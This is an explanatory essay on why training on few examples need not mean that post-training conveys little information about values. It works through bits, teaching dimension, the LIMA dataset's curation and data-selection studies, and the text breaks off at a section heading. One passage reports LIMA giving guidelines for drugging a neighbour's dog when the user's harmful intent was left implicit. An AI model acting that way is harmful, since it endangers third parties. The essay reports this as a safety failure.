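# Why training on few examples does not imply few bits of alignment information

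## What is inferred from small training sets, and what a bit measures

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers turn one into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in two stages. In pre-training, they run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or follow requests. Given a request for a recipe, it may produce a recipe, a second request, or the rest of a forum thread. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model's behavior. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which *Large Language Models* (2026) describes as training on instructions paired with example answers. Preference training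 often follows, using records of which answers people prefer.

Pre-training takes terabytes of text, but post-training can take very little. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a base model into a capable assistant with 1,000 carefully chosen examples. To explain this, they proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities from pre-training, and that what it learns from alignment is "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In other words, the base model can already write in many ways, and it learns from alignment which of them to use with people. They reasoned that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune the model.

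A corollary of the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a small training set can be enough to align a pretrained model. Zhou and colleagues also reasoned in the other direction, taking the success of so few examples as strong support for the hypothesis. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) call this the "data view", in which adapting a model is superficial because a few data points can do it.

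Researchers disagree about the hypothesis. Nathan Lambert calls it wrong in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found that scores in skills such as mathematics and coding keep rising as a power law with the number of fine-tuning examples, which fits poorly with the corollary. Sources also differ on how many examples count as few. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives the rough industry norm for instruction tuning as "only" a million prompts. Still, the idea that post-training mainly draws on what a model already contains persists. The introduction to *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) describes post-training as changing what a model stores much less than what is accessible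 in it, and puts the data needed for a competitive specialised assistant at a few thousand curated examples. In *the persona selection model* (2026), Anthropic researchers report a common view among some developers that post-training teaches little that is fundamentally new, but add that how far this is true is very poorly understood.

Most of that dispute concerns skills. The word "alignment" invites a further step, because in AI safety it usually means that a model has the values its developers intend, and a reader who takes it that way will hear the hypothesis as a claim about values. (Vergara-Browne and colleagues saw the risk of confusion and write of models as "adapted" to a task, not "aligned".) By a model's values one can mean its lasting tendencies to favour some conduct and outcomes over others, which show most clearly where considerations conflict. Carried over to values, the reasoning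 goes roughly like this:

1. A base model becomes a usable assistant after about a thousand examples.
2. A thousand examples hold little information.
3. So post-training can have put only a little information into the model.
4. So post-training adds little to the model's values, and whatever the assistant favours, it favours because of pre-training.

The argument starts from a true observation. With some provisos, it is also right to infer that data containing little information adds little information to the model. Its weak points are that it treats the number of examples as a measure of information, and that it assumes an amount that is small compared with pre-training is also small compared with what it takes to specify values.

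The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models that were pre-trained on different mixes of text about AI and then given the same post-training. Models pre-trained on favourable accounts of AI remained better aligned than the baselines. This is direct evidence that pre-training has a lasting effect on values, and it does not depend on post-training with few examples, since the supervised part alone used 2.15 million conversations.

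### Bits, entropy and description length

A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Eight equally likely options take three bits, since three yes/no questions, each halving the field, will find the right one. In general n equally likely options take log₂ n bits. When the options are not equally likely, an outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so an outcome with one chance in eight carries three bits and a near-certainty carries almost none. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

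H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits, because its result is easy to predict.

Entropy is also the minimum average number of bits needed to record the outcomes, and a good code comes close to it. Such a code needs probabilities for the outcomes, which a language model can supply. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that a model's loss on an answer, −log₂ of the probability it gave that answer, is the number of bits needed to write the answer down for a reader who has the same model. A token takes a small fraction of a bit if the model gave it a probability close to 1, and about ten bits if the probability was one in a thousand.

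The description length of a training set given a model is the total number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions. It therefore depends on the model as well as the text. A thousand polite, predictable answers take fewer bits to encode than a thousand eccentric ones with the same number of words, and a better base model reduces the number for both.

Mutual information links two unknowns. Call the person or team who chooses, filters, edits and writes the examples the curator. Let V stand for the curator's values and D for the dataset. Then

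I(V; D) = H(V) − H(V | D)

is the uncertainty about V before anyone looks at the data, less the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The quantity is symmetrical, and it can exceed neither the entropy of V nor the entropy of D. Both limits matter below.

### Four quantities that come apart

Someone who calls a training set small may be referring to the number of examples, the description length of the data, the information in the data about the curator's values, or how much training changes behaviour. These quantities can differ by orders of magnitude, and none of them determines the others.

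Two training sets with a thousand examples each can take very different numbers of bits to encode. A thousand yes/no labels take at most 1,000 bits for a reader who already has the questions. A thousand written answers of 500 tokens each take a million bits at an average of two bits per token, a figure chosen only for illustration.

A long description, in turn, may contain nothing about anyone's values. Suppose the curator sets those thousand yes/no labels by tossing a coin. Sending them still takes 1,000 bits, but they reveal no rule because there was none. Donoway and colleagues formalize this with excess description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the training labels while the model learns from them, minus the number the finished model would still need for the same number of fresh labels. For coin tosses, both numbers are about 1,000, so the difference is about zero.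 More realistically, a set of long, accurate answers about soil chemistry may run to a million bits, nearly all of which would have been the same whoever compiled the answers.

The size of a behavioural change is also distinct from the number of bits needed to specify it. Suppose a base model already has two well-formed habits for cases where a user's wishes conflict with a third party's safety, and training only settles which one applies. That choice takes one bit, but the resulting assistants would behave differently in every such case. Conversely, Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves one bit per answer, but applies to 1% of inputs, improves average prediction by only about 0.01 bits per answer. Averages can therefore be a poor measure of values, because serious conflicts between considerations are rare in ordinary traffic. A rule about them can barely change the average,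 however much it matters when a conflict arises.

Measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed requires examining that behaviour. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels did this for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, and found that safety-related values increased during supervised fine-tuning and decreased during the preference training that followed. They could also predict the changes of the preference stage from its dataset, without running the training, by examining how the model's internal activations differed on the training pairs. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. They could not have predicted even the direction of the change from the number of pairs.

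### The limit that the length of the data sets

The sound part of the inference is a simple theorem, which Donoway and colleagues illustrate with a story. Alice has post-trained a model and wants to send it to Bob. They have the same base model and have agreed on every detail of the training procedure. Alice could send all the new weights, which might take billions of bits, but she can use far fewer by sending the training data instead. For each example, she encodes the answer using the model in its current state, Bob decodes it with his identical copy, and both then make the same update. After the last example, their weights match exactly.

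Write W₀ for the base model's weights, W for the trained weights and K(W | W₀) for the length of the shortest program that produces W from W₀. Then

K(W | W₀) ≤ L(D | W₀) + c

where L is the length of the data under a code of this kind and c is a constant for the training code, its settings and the random seed. In the story Bob already has the prompts, so Alice pays only for the answers. If he lacks them she must send those too, and L has to include them.

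Vergara-Browne and colleagues construct programs of this form, which consist of a short script and training data that the model itself has compressed. The resulting bound can be far tighter than one based on the size of the model. Other researchers had compressed the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per parameter. The largest dataset that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used was about 3 × 10⁷ bits, while their smallest model has 3 × 10⁹ parameters. Describing the change through the data is therefore about a hundred times shorter, even though training may have altered every weight.

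A matching limit holds for values. If the curator's values reach the model only through the data, the trained weights cannot reveal more about those values than the data do:

I(V; W) ≤ I(V; D) ≤ H(D)

A developer's choices can add information that is not in the dataset. For example, a developer who trains eight versions of a model and keeps the one whose manner they like best adds up to three bits. The choice of base model, learning rate or stopping point can add information in the same way. These additions are usually small compared with the information in the data, but not necessarily compared with the part that concerns values.

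A small dataset does limit what post-training can add, but the limit in the inequality depends on the dataset's length in bits, not on the number of examples. For the thousand 500-token answers above, the limit is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. That is about one part in eight million of a terabyte of pre-training text, so post-training does add little by comparison. But the size of the pre-training corpus has no bearing on whether a million bits is enough to specify a set of values. Twenty bits are enough to single out one option from a million, and a hundred bits can single out one from more options than anyone could list. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify a set of values to a reader who already has a base model. A limit of a million bits would leave ample room if the answer were a few thousand, but would be far too low if it were a billion.

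### Sixteen rules and one answer

In a toy case, a curator follows one of 16 rules, which an observer considers equally likely. The curator picks one of 1,024 candidate answers to a single prompt as the training example. Identifying the pick takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, while identifying the rule takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Mutual information cannot exceed either entropy, so the pick reveals at most four bits about the rule. The exact amount depends on how the curator picks.

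| How the curator picks | Entropy of the pick (bits) | Revealed about the rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own single answer | 4 | 4 |
| Each rule has its own 64 acceptable answers, and the curator takes any one of them | 10 | 4 |
| Half the time the rule's own answer, half the time any of the 1,024 at random | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| All 16 rules favour the same answer | 0 | 0 |
| Any answer at random, whatever the rule | 10 | 0 |

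If each of the 16 rules leads to a different answer, one example identifies the rule. For an observer who knows the rules, the pick then has only four bits of entropy, although its label uses ten, because only 16 of the 1,024 answers are possible. If each rule has 64 answers of its own, the pick contains ten bits, of which four identify the rule and six are noise. A pick made at random from all 1,024 answers also contains ten bits but gives no information about the rule.

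When all the rules agree, the observer learns nothing about which one the curator holds, however carefully the curator chooses, because a curator with any of the other 15 would have made the same choice. A thousand such examples would add nothing either. Much real training data resembles this case. Examples are informative about values when people with different values would have chosen differently.

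A single yes/no label can sometimes give the learner more than one bit about the rule, but it can't do so on average. If exactly one of the 16 rules answers yes to a question, a yes label eliminates 15 rules and gives the learner four bits. That happens one time in 16. The other 15 times, the label is no, which eliminates one rule and gives log₂(16/15), or about 0.09 bits. The average gain is 0.34 bits, below the one bit that a binary label can hold. In one passage, Donoway and colleagues mistakenly suggest that a label's mutual information with the rule can be larger than the label's own entropy. Elsewhere in the same paper they state the correct bound, which is the smaller of the logarithm of the number of labels and the logarithm of the number of rules. An answer picked from 1,024 can carry four bits about the rule because there are enough possible answers for each of the 16 rules to give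 a different one.

The number sixteen was chosen for convenience. A real curator's values do not come from a short known list, so the uncertainty about them is probably far greater than four bits. The ten bits of the pick may then be the lower of the two upper limits.

### A thousand items from a million

Curators often only select from existing items. Suppose a curator keeps 1,000 items from a pool of a million. The number of possible sets is "a million choose a thousand", and its base-2 logarithm is about 11,400 bits, or 11.4 bits per item. That is about 1.4 kilobytes, the size of a longish paragraph of plain text. Listing the items by number would take about 19,900 bits, but the extra 8,500 would record their order, which a set does not have.

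This figure is an upper limit on selection information, meaning what an observer can learn about a curator's judgment from the choice of items. The actual amount may be far lower. If the curator draws the thousand items at random, identifying the set still takes 11,400 bits, but the set reveals nothing about the curator's judgment. If the curator keeps the thousand longest items, the rule fits in a short sentence, and an observer who guesses it needs almost no further bits to reconstruct the set. The amount approaches the limit only if the curator's judgment involves many fine distinctions that affect which items stay. Selection can nevertheless carry a signal that no reader would notice. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the training sets differ only in which near-identical variant of each image another model picked.

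Adding the 11,400 bits to the length of the text would count the selection twice, because anyone who has both the text and the pool can look up which items the curator kept. If the thousand items take a million bits to encode given the base model, the total is still a million, not 1,011,400. The same message takes 11,400 bits to send to a reader who has the pool and a million to send to one who does not.

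The lower figure, 11,400 bits, is the most that a selection can reveal about a curator who only chooses items from a pool that somebody else gathered without regard to the curator's values. This limit holds however long the items are. Once the curator edits the answers or writes new ones, it no longer holds, and the length of the edited and written text matters.

### Why chosen examples do more than random ones

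Everything so far limits what a small set can carry. Computer scientists have also studied how few examples a helpful teacher needs, and their results explain why the count is such a poor guide. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a class of concepts. A concept here is a rule that sorts every possible item into yes or no. A set of labelled examples teaches a concept if no other concept in the class fits all of them. For each concept, take the smallest set that teaches it. The teaching dimension is the size of that set for the concept that needs the most:

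TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of (the fewest examples that single out c)

The standard example is an assistant that should help with requests below some threshold on a risk scale from 0 to 1 and decline those above it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples it takes to locate such a threshold to within 0.001. A learner given random examples needs on the order of 1,000, because the threshold could lie anywhere between the nearest examples on either side. A learner that chooses which points to ask about needs about ten, because it can halve the remaining range with each question. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above, whatever the required precision.

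The number of examples thus falls from 1,000 to ten to two, but the information about the threshold hardly changes. Locating a point to within a thousandth of the scale takes log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits, in every case. When the learner searches by halving, each answer supplies one bit. When the teacher chooses the two examples, their positions carry the bits, so the teacher has to give those positions to three decimal places. For example, the teacher can supply this precision with a request at 0.412 labeled "help" and one at 0.413 labeled "decline".

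The same holds for rules with more dimensions. Goldman and Kearns prove that teaching a box in d dimensions takes exactly 2 + 2d examples: two opposite corners as positive examples and, for each corner, its d neighbours just outside the box as negative ones. In ten dimensions, with 1,000 steps along each, specifying one of the possible boxes takes about 190 bits, but a teacher can convey it with 22 examples.

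Choosing examples carefully does not always reduce the number needed. Goldman and Kearns also describe a class in which one rule says yes to every item, and each of the other rules says yes to every item but one. For example, the first rule might be "always tell the truth", while each of the others allows a lie in one particular situation. To teach the rule without exceptions, the teacher must show every situation, because any situation left out might be the exception. With 1,000 situations, the teacher needs 1,000 examples to identify one of 1,001 rules, which is only about ten bits of information. If the exceptionless rule is removed from the class, one example is enough to teach any of the others. A large training set can therefore convey few bits, just as a small one can convey many.

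The classical theory assumes a learner that keeps every rule consistent with the examples and favours none of them. Modern learners, including language models, instead settle on a single rule by optimisation. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) extends the theory to learners that do this, for which the teacher must account for the rules the learner favours. Zhu and colleagues give the example of teaching a straight line through the origin. If the learner fits by ordinary least squares, one point on the line is enough. If it also shrinks its estimates towards zero, the same point teaches the wrong slope, and the teacher must place it slightly off the line to compensate. Zhu and colleagues describe teaching as coding, in which the teacher encodes the target as a set of examples and the learning algorithm decodes it. Goldman and Kearns exclude codes arranged in advance between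 teacher and learner, in which an example would serve merely as a serial number for the rule, by requiring that the examples lead *any* consistent learner to the target.

In all of these cases, a few examples are enough only if the learner can already represent the candidate rules. Two examples fix a threshold for a learner that considers only thresholds, but a learner that also allows the answer to switch back and forth along the scale would learn only about one tiny stretch of it. With language models, pre-training supplies most of the candidates. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. One example can show which kind is wanted, because the model could already produce each of them. *The persona selection model* describes post-training in similar terms. The base model holds many hypotheses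 about the assistant character (is it helpful, rude, manipulative?), and each training example raises the weight of those that would have predicted it. On this account, pre-training explains why a few examples can be enough, but the examples still determine which candidate is selected. If the base model has no adequate representation of the curator's intended rule, two well-placed examples will not convey it, and the curator has to specify it with much more data.

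## LIMA: a thousand curated examples

The thousand-example result comes from LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment". Zhou and colleagues, a team from Meta and three universities, fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with responses, using no reinforcement learning or preference data. Everything LIMA learned after pre-training therefore came from those examples and a few choices about the training run. The team described both in enough detail to trace who decided what.

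### Whose judgment went into the examples

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) | Who decided what went in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | Forum voters, then automatic filters |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | Forum voters, then automatic filters |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | The site's writers and moderators, then a random draw |
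| Reddit's WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | Reddit voters, then the curators by hand |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | The curators (tasks), then a random draw and light edits |
| The curators' own prompts | 200 | 334 | The curators |

Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer communities. The curators discarded five niche ones and divided the rest into 75 on science and technology and 99 on everything else. They drew 200 questions from each group, using a sampling method that gave small communities a better chance. Within a community they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. A score is upvotes minus downvotes, so the 400 answers received at least 4,000 upvotes in total. The judgment of whether an answer was correct or useful came mostly from the voters.

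The curators applied their own judgment through the filters. They wanted text that could pass for the work of a helpful AI assistant, so they removed answers under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, answers that referred to other answers, and answers written in the first person. They also removed links and images. Excluding "I" and "my" affects content as well as tone, because it removes answers in which people described what they had done or what they believed.

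To sample wikiHow, a site with more than 240,000 how-to articles, the curators each time drew one of 19 categories at random and then an article within it. The title became the prompt and the article became the response, with "This article" changed to "The following answer". Reddit voters often reward jokes and trolling, so the curators picked 150 stories and poems by hand from the most upvoted posts. They also took 70 questions from another part of Reddit, but only as test prompts, because the top answers were unreliable. Super-Natural Instructions is an existing collection of language tasks. The curators chose 50 tasks, such as summarising and paraphrasing, and took one random example of each.

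The curators wrote the remaining 200 examples themselves. One group wrote prompts based on their own interests and those of their friends, and the team wrote answers in a single tone. Many answers acknowledge the question before addressing it, because early experiments suggested that this pattern improved the model. Thirteen training prompts are toxic or malicious to some degree, and the curators wrote responses that decline all or part of the request and explain why.

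A second group wrote most of the test prompts. Zhou and colleagues concede that the two groups had significant contact and came to share some assumptions, so the test partly reflects the tastes of the people who made the training set.

The curators added some examples after seeing where the model failed. An early version struggled when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points, so the team added six examples with such constraints. The model could then write a marketing plan under five requested headings, although the training set contained no marketing plans. The curators acted much like the helpful teacher in teaching theory, who knows the learner and chooses examples that address its mistakes.

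The team also chose which version of the model to keep. Training ran for 15 passes over the data. The usual automatic signal for when to stop was useless, because the model's predictions of held-out text got worse while its answers got better. So the team compared answers to 50 development prompts and picked a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes. If they saved one version per pass, they chose among six, which adds at most 2.6 bits. That is tiny compared with the information in the dataset, but nearly all of it is about which answers the team preferred.

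### A million bits, mostly about other things

The full training set has roughly 750,000 tokens, of which about 685,000 are in the responses, going by the averages in the table. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* reports a loss of about 0.58 per token for a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters on unseen school maths problems. Such losses are usually in natural-logarithm units, which would make this about 0.8 bits per token. This should be a low estimate for LIMA's responses, because forum answers and fiction are harder to predict than worked arithmetic, and LLaMA had not been trained on this format.

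One to three bits per token is a reasonable working range, though the upper end is assumed rather than measured. This gives 0.75 to 2.25 million bits for the whole set. The order of magnitude is fairly safe. Even without a predictive model, encoding each token as one of the 32,000 in LLaMA's vocabulary takes only 15 bits per token, or about 11 million in all.

So LIMA's thousand examples hold something like a million bits, which is the most they can convey about anyone's values. They actually convey much less, because most of the text would have been the same whoever compiled it. One example explains the difference between the minimum and the infimum of a set of numbers. A curator with quite different values who wanted a clear answer to that question would have kept the same one. Another example discusses whether the Millennium Falcon, the spaceship in *Star Wars*, was mass-produced, and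 mentions a serial number that ends in six digits and three letters. For a reader who can't guess them, those nine characters take about 34 bits, enough to single out one option from 17 billion, but they contain no information about how an assistant should treat people.

wikiHow articles make up just over half of the response tokens, and they do contain values. One of them explains how to be a lazy college student and suggests that a little laziness may be good for us. LIMA's curators did not choose that advice, since the article came up in a random draw. It reflects the outlook of the people who wrote and moderated it. A model trained on the set can pick up such attitudes, but they are evidence about the values of wikiHow's contributors and only very indirectly about the curators'.

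The curators' own contribution is smaller and can be bounded roughly. The published description of the Stack Exchange filters is about 200 words long, or under a thousand bits at the rates above. Anyone with the forum's archive, the description and the random draws could rebuild that part of the set, so the filters carry no more information about the curators than those words do. The answers the curators wrote themselves make up about a tenth of the response text, or 67,000 to 200,000 bits, and most of that again concerns subject matter, such as the geography of Bhutan or what to do at a first academic conference. The curators addressed what an assistant should not do, and why, most directly in 13 refusals. If these are of average length, they come to between 4,000 and 13,000 bits, well under 1% of the total for all responses.

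### What the comparisons measured

Zhou and colleagues compared LIMA with products available in April 2023 on 300 prompts. Crowd workers saw a prompt with two responses and marked one as significantly better, or neither. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also beat a version of the same LLaMA model that the team trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. Workers agreed about 82% of the time, with ties counting half.

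These results were striking in 2023, but the percentages slightly overstate LIMA's performance because they count ties in its favour. For the first one, workers found GPT-4 significantly better in the other 57% of cases. When the team graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, they judged half excellent, 38% acceptable and 12% failures.

To find out what mattered in the data, the team trained a smaller LLaMA model on various sets and had ChatGPT grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples in each set, the model scored about half a point higher when trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers than on unfiltered ones. It also scored higher than when trained on wikiHow articles, whose prompts are less varied because they are all "how to" questions, though the two sources differ in other ways too. Training on up to sixteen times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples did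 not improve the score.

LIMA improved at conversation with very little extra data. Its original training examples were all single exchanges, and in live conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. The team then added 30 dialogues, ten they wrote themselves and twenty edited from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained from the base model, LLaMA. Failures fell to one in 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. LLaMA had presumably seen a great deal of dialogue in pre-training and needed only to learn when to produce it.

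All of these measurements concern chat quality. They support the view that a base model can already write good answers and that a small, varied set of examples brings them out. They have little to do with values, since a chatbot that gave slightly better answers nine times in ten and abused the user the tenth time could easily win such a comparison. Zhou and colleagues also ran no standard benchmarks, though benchmarks have their own flaws (their questions may have leaked into the training data), and human judgment is a fair test of whether people like an answer.

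One small test is relevant to values. The team considered 30 of the 300 prompts potentially sensitive, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of them. It responded safely to six of the ten prompts with malicious intent and to 18 of the other 20. When a user asked how to get a colleague to leave his girlfriend, LIMA called it unethical to break up a happy couple and suggested the user focus on their own life. Another user wanted to slip something that would look natural into the food of a neighbour's barking dog. LIMA replied that it had used an antihistamine on dogs before, and gave guidelines for doing so. It had learned to refuse some openly bad requests, but it did worse when the user left the bad intent implicit.

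The test is too small to support much stronger conclusions. With 30 prompts, a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%, and with ten prompts the range is wider. The team wrote most of the test prompts themselves and may have missed their model's weak points. They also did not run the sensitive prompts as a separate test on the other chatbots, or on a version of LIMA trained without the 13 refusals, so the contribution of those refusals is unknown. The base model, or the generally sober tone of the other 987 examples, may account for much of the 80%.

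Whether a thousand examples are enough also depends on the standard the model must meet. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, a small set can "sufficiently tune" a model, but Zhou and colleagues don't define what level is sufficient. They acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample can produce a weak response. An assistant that handles 80% of sensitive requests safely may be fine as a demonstration, but over a million such requests it would give 200,000 unsafe answers. LIMA is good evidence that a thousand examples suffice for pleasing chat, but the little evidence it provides about reliable conduct suggests that they don't suffice for that.

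### Style after a hundred examples

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama-3 8B on LIMA's dataset, and separately on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. On new GSM8K problems, the model trained on LIMA's data got 14.7% right and the maths-trained model 46.5%. GPT-4o then compared their answers using the LIMA team's instructions for judges. It preferred the model trained on LIMA's data 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model 0.24% of the time. The judge rewarded answers that sounded like a good assistant's, even though most of them were wrong. On questions that require combining several facts, however, the judge preferred a model specialised for them, which was also more accurate (36% against 21%).

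They also separated style from reasoning by having GPT-4o sort the mistakes of models trained on none, 100, 1,000 or all of the available examples. It labelled each wrong answer for errors of format, reasoning and, in maths, calculation. Format errors dropped sharply after 100 examples and then changed little, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. Raghavendra and colleagues add that the total number of mistakes tracked reasoning errors more closely than format errors, but with four training sizes per model that is weak evidence compared with how differently the two kinds of error fell.

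The superficial alignment hypothesis thus holds up well for style. A hundred examples, a tenth as many as LIMA used, were enough to set the form of an answer. The hypothesis looks wrong for skills, or at least much too strong.

Values might resemble either. Acknowledging the question first is one habit that applies to every prompt, so any handful of examples will display it. Weighing a tired parent's wish for quiet against the welfare of somebody else's dog is different, because the right response depends on the details of the case. If the base model already has a good sense of such cases, a few examples may be enough. Otherwise, conduct would probably improve slowly with more data, as maths does. The LIMA experiments and those of Raghavendra and colleagues can't show which is true, because neither measured how conduct changes with the number of examples.

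### Would a random thousand have done as well?

A good objection to focusing on LIMA's curation is that a random subset of the same size might train an equally good model. If it does, the curators' choices conveyed nothing that mattered, and looking for their judgment in the data would be pointless.

Testing this requires sets of equal size, but many well-known results compare sets of different sizes. *LIMI* (2025), which applies LIMA's idea to AI agents, reports that 78 curated samples beat 10,000 from another source. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that a selected tenth of a dataset beats the full dataset in nearly every test. Both results suggest that much training data is redundant or harmful. But both comparisons change the number of examples as well as which ones are chosen, and a random tenth might also have beaten the full dataset.

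In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) also used 1,000 examples, but instead of curating them carefully, they took the ones in Alpaca with the longest responses. GPT-4 preferred Llama-2-7B trained on these examples in 46.3% of cases and the same model trained on LIMA's data in 28.3%. With the larger Llama-2-13B, the advantage disappeared until the team had another model rewrite the long responses to improve them. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), a model trained on a thousand Alpaca examples outscored one trained on LIMA's thousand in all seven categories of a chat test.

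This does seem to reduce the value of LIMA's hand curation. The rule "keep the thousand longest" describes a curator's judgment in a few dozen bits, and for chat quality it worked about as well as a research team's curation. But the rule was applied to Alpaca, whose responses came from DaVinci003, a model OpenAI had already trained on people's preferences. Those responses therefore reflect a great deal of earlier post-training, including decisions by OpenAI's annotators about what an assistant should say. Zhao and colleagues could select from text already written in an assistant's manner, whereas LIMA's curators had to produce that manner from forum posts.

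Other researchers have compared selection methods with random sampling. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested four popular methods on four datasets, with sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. On a standard chat benchmark, only one method consistently beat random selection. Another ranked first with 5,000 examples from one dataset but last with 10,000 from the same dataset. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reported much the same for large pools, where no method beat 10,000 random examples by more than a point on average and no difference was statistically significant.

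Newer studies have had more mixed results. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used the training data of Tülu, a family of open assistants. They compared the developers' hand-made mixes against random sets of the same size from the same sources. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) selected the examples whose written-out reasoning had the best structure, and the researchers predicted that this set would win by more than two points. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, selected for coverage by grouping the pool into clusters of similar examples and taking one from each. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* selected examples containing information that the model did not yet seem able to use.

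| Study | Examples in each set | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, Tülu 2 mix | 326,000 | 49.5 | 47.5 |
| Ivison and colleagues, Tülu 3 mix | 939,000 | 73.3 | 74.7 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 15,607 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| Pandia and colleagues, general knowledge | 2,500 | 62.6 | 61.2 |
| Pandia and colleagues, programming | 2,500 | 31.8 | 36.5 |
| *Model-Aware Data Selection*, maths, code and science | 8,000 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

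The scores come from different tests, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Random selection wins twice and nearly ties once, and even the clear wins for selection are modest. (In the programming test, selection for coverage did overtake random choice once the sets were twice as large.)

Pandia and colleagues offer a plausible reason why random choice is so hard to beat. Methods that select difficult examples tend to pick many of the same kind, while a random sample resembles the whole pool. Across their three question-answering datasets, the less a subset resembled the pool, the worse the trained model did, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. They have not shown that poor coverage causes the lower scores, but the explanation fits with LIMA. Its curators worked hard to spread their examples over many forums and categories, which achieved by hand some of the coverage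 that a random draw from a balanced pool provides automatically.

### What a tie with random choice implies

If a random subset ties with a curated one, the choice of examples conveyed nothing that the benchmark could measure. This limits only the selection information relevant to that benchmark. A thousand random answers of LIMA's length also hold about a million bits, and a model trained on them learns from what their writers wrote. If training on most subsets of a pool has the same effect, the information behind that effect is present throughout the pool and came from whoever created it.

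The random samples in these studies usually came from data that had already been curated. Ivison and colleagues, for example, drew theirs from datasets that Tülu's developers had chosen for training an assistant. Selection matters more when the pool is less curated, as with the half-point gain from filtering raw Stack Exchange answers. Diddee and Ippolito found further evidence that selection matters when they drew random sets only from examples that none of their selection methods had picked. In most tests, these sets did worse than all the others. The methods were identifying better examples, but an ordinary random sample contained enough of them to perform about as well.

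When selected examples do beat random ones, the size of the gain doesn't measure how many bits of information went into the selection. The method in *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* nearly doubled the improvement that random examples brought, from 4.6 points to 8.8. But anyone who runs it on the same model and pool will get essentially the same 8,000 examples. The selection depends on what the model lacks, so it contains almost no information about the values of the person who made it.

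An average score can also understate how much the choice of examples changes a model. In one experiment, Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 examples from the Tülu 3 pool for their similarity to a set of demanding chat prompts. They compared the result with training on a random set of the same size, drawn evenly from all the sources in the pool. The selected examples raised the score on a chat benchmark from 72.4 to 84.5 but lowered the score for answering questions in several languages from 68.8 to 49.4. The hand-made Tülu 2 mix had a milder effect. Its average score was two points higher than that of random selection, and most of that lead came from the chat benchmark, where it scored 54.4 against 43.2.

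None of these studies tested whether the selected and random sets gave the models different values. They measured knowledge, reasoning, programming and how appealing the answers were, so models trained on two sets that tied might still handle a harmful request differently. There is some reason to expect a difference, because examples of how to handle such requests can be so rare that a random sample misses them.

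Suppose someone draws 100 of LIMA's 1,000 examples at random, which the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues suggest may be about enough to settle the style. On average the draw will include 1.3 of the 13 refusals, but about one draw in four will include none. Assistants trained on different draws would probably sound much the same and score about the same for helpfulness, but some would have trained on several refusals and others on none. A thousand examples drawn at random from the forums would probably not include even one in which an AI assistant declines a request and explains why. LIMA's curators could not select their refusals from Stack Exchange or wikiHow, so they wrote them.

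## Written instructions: the URIAL prompt and AI constitutions

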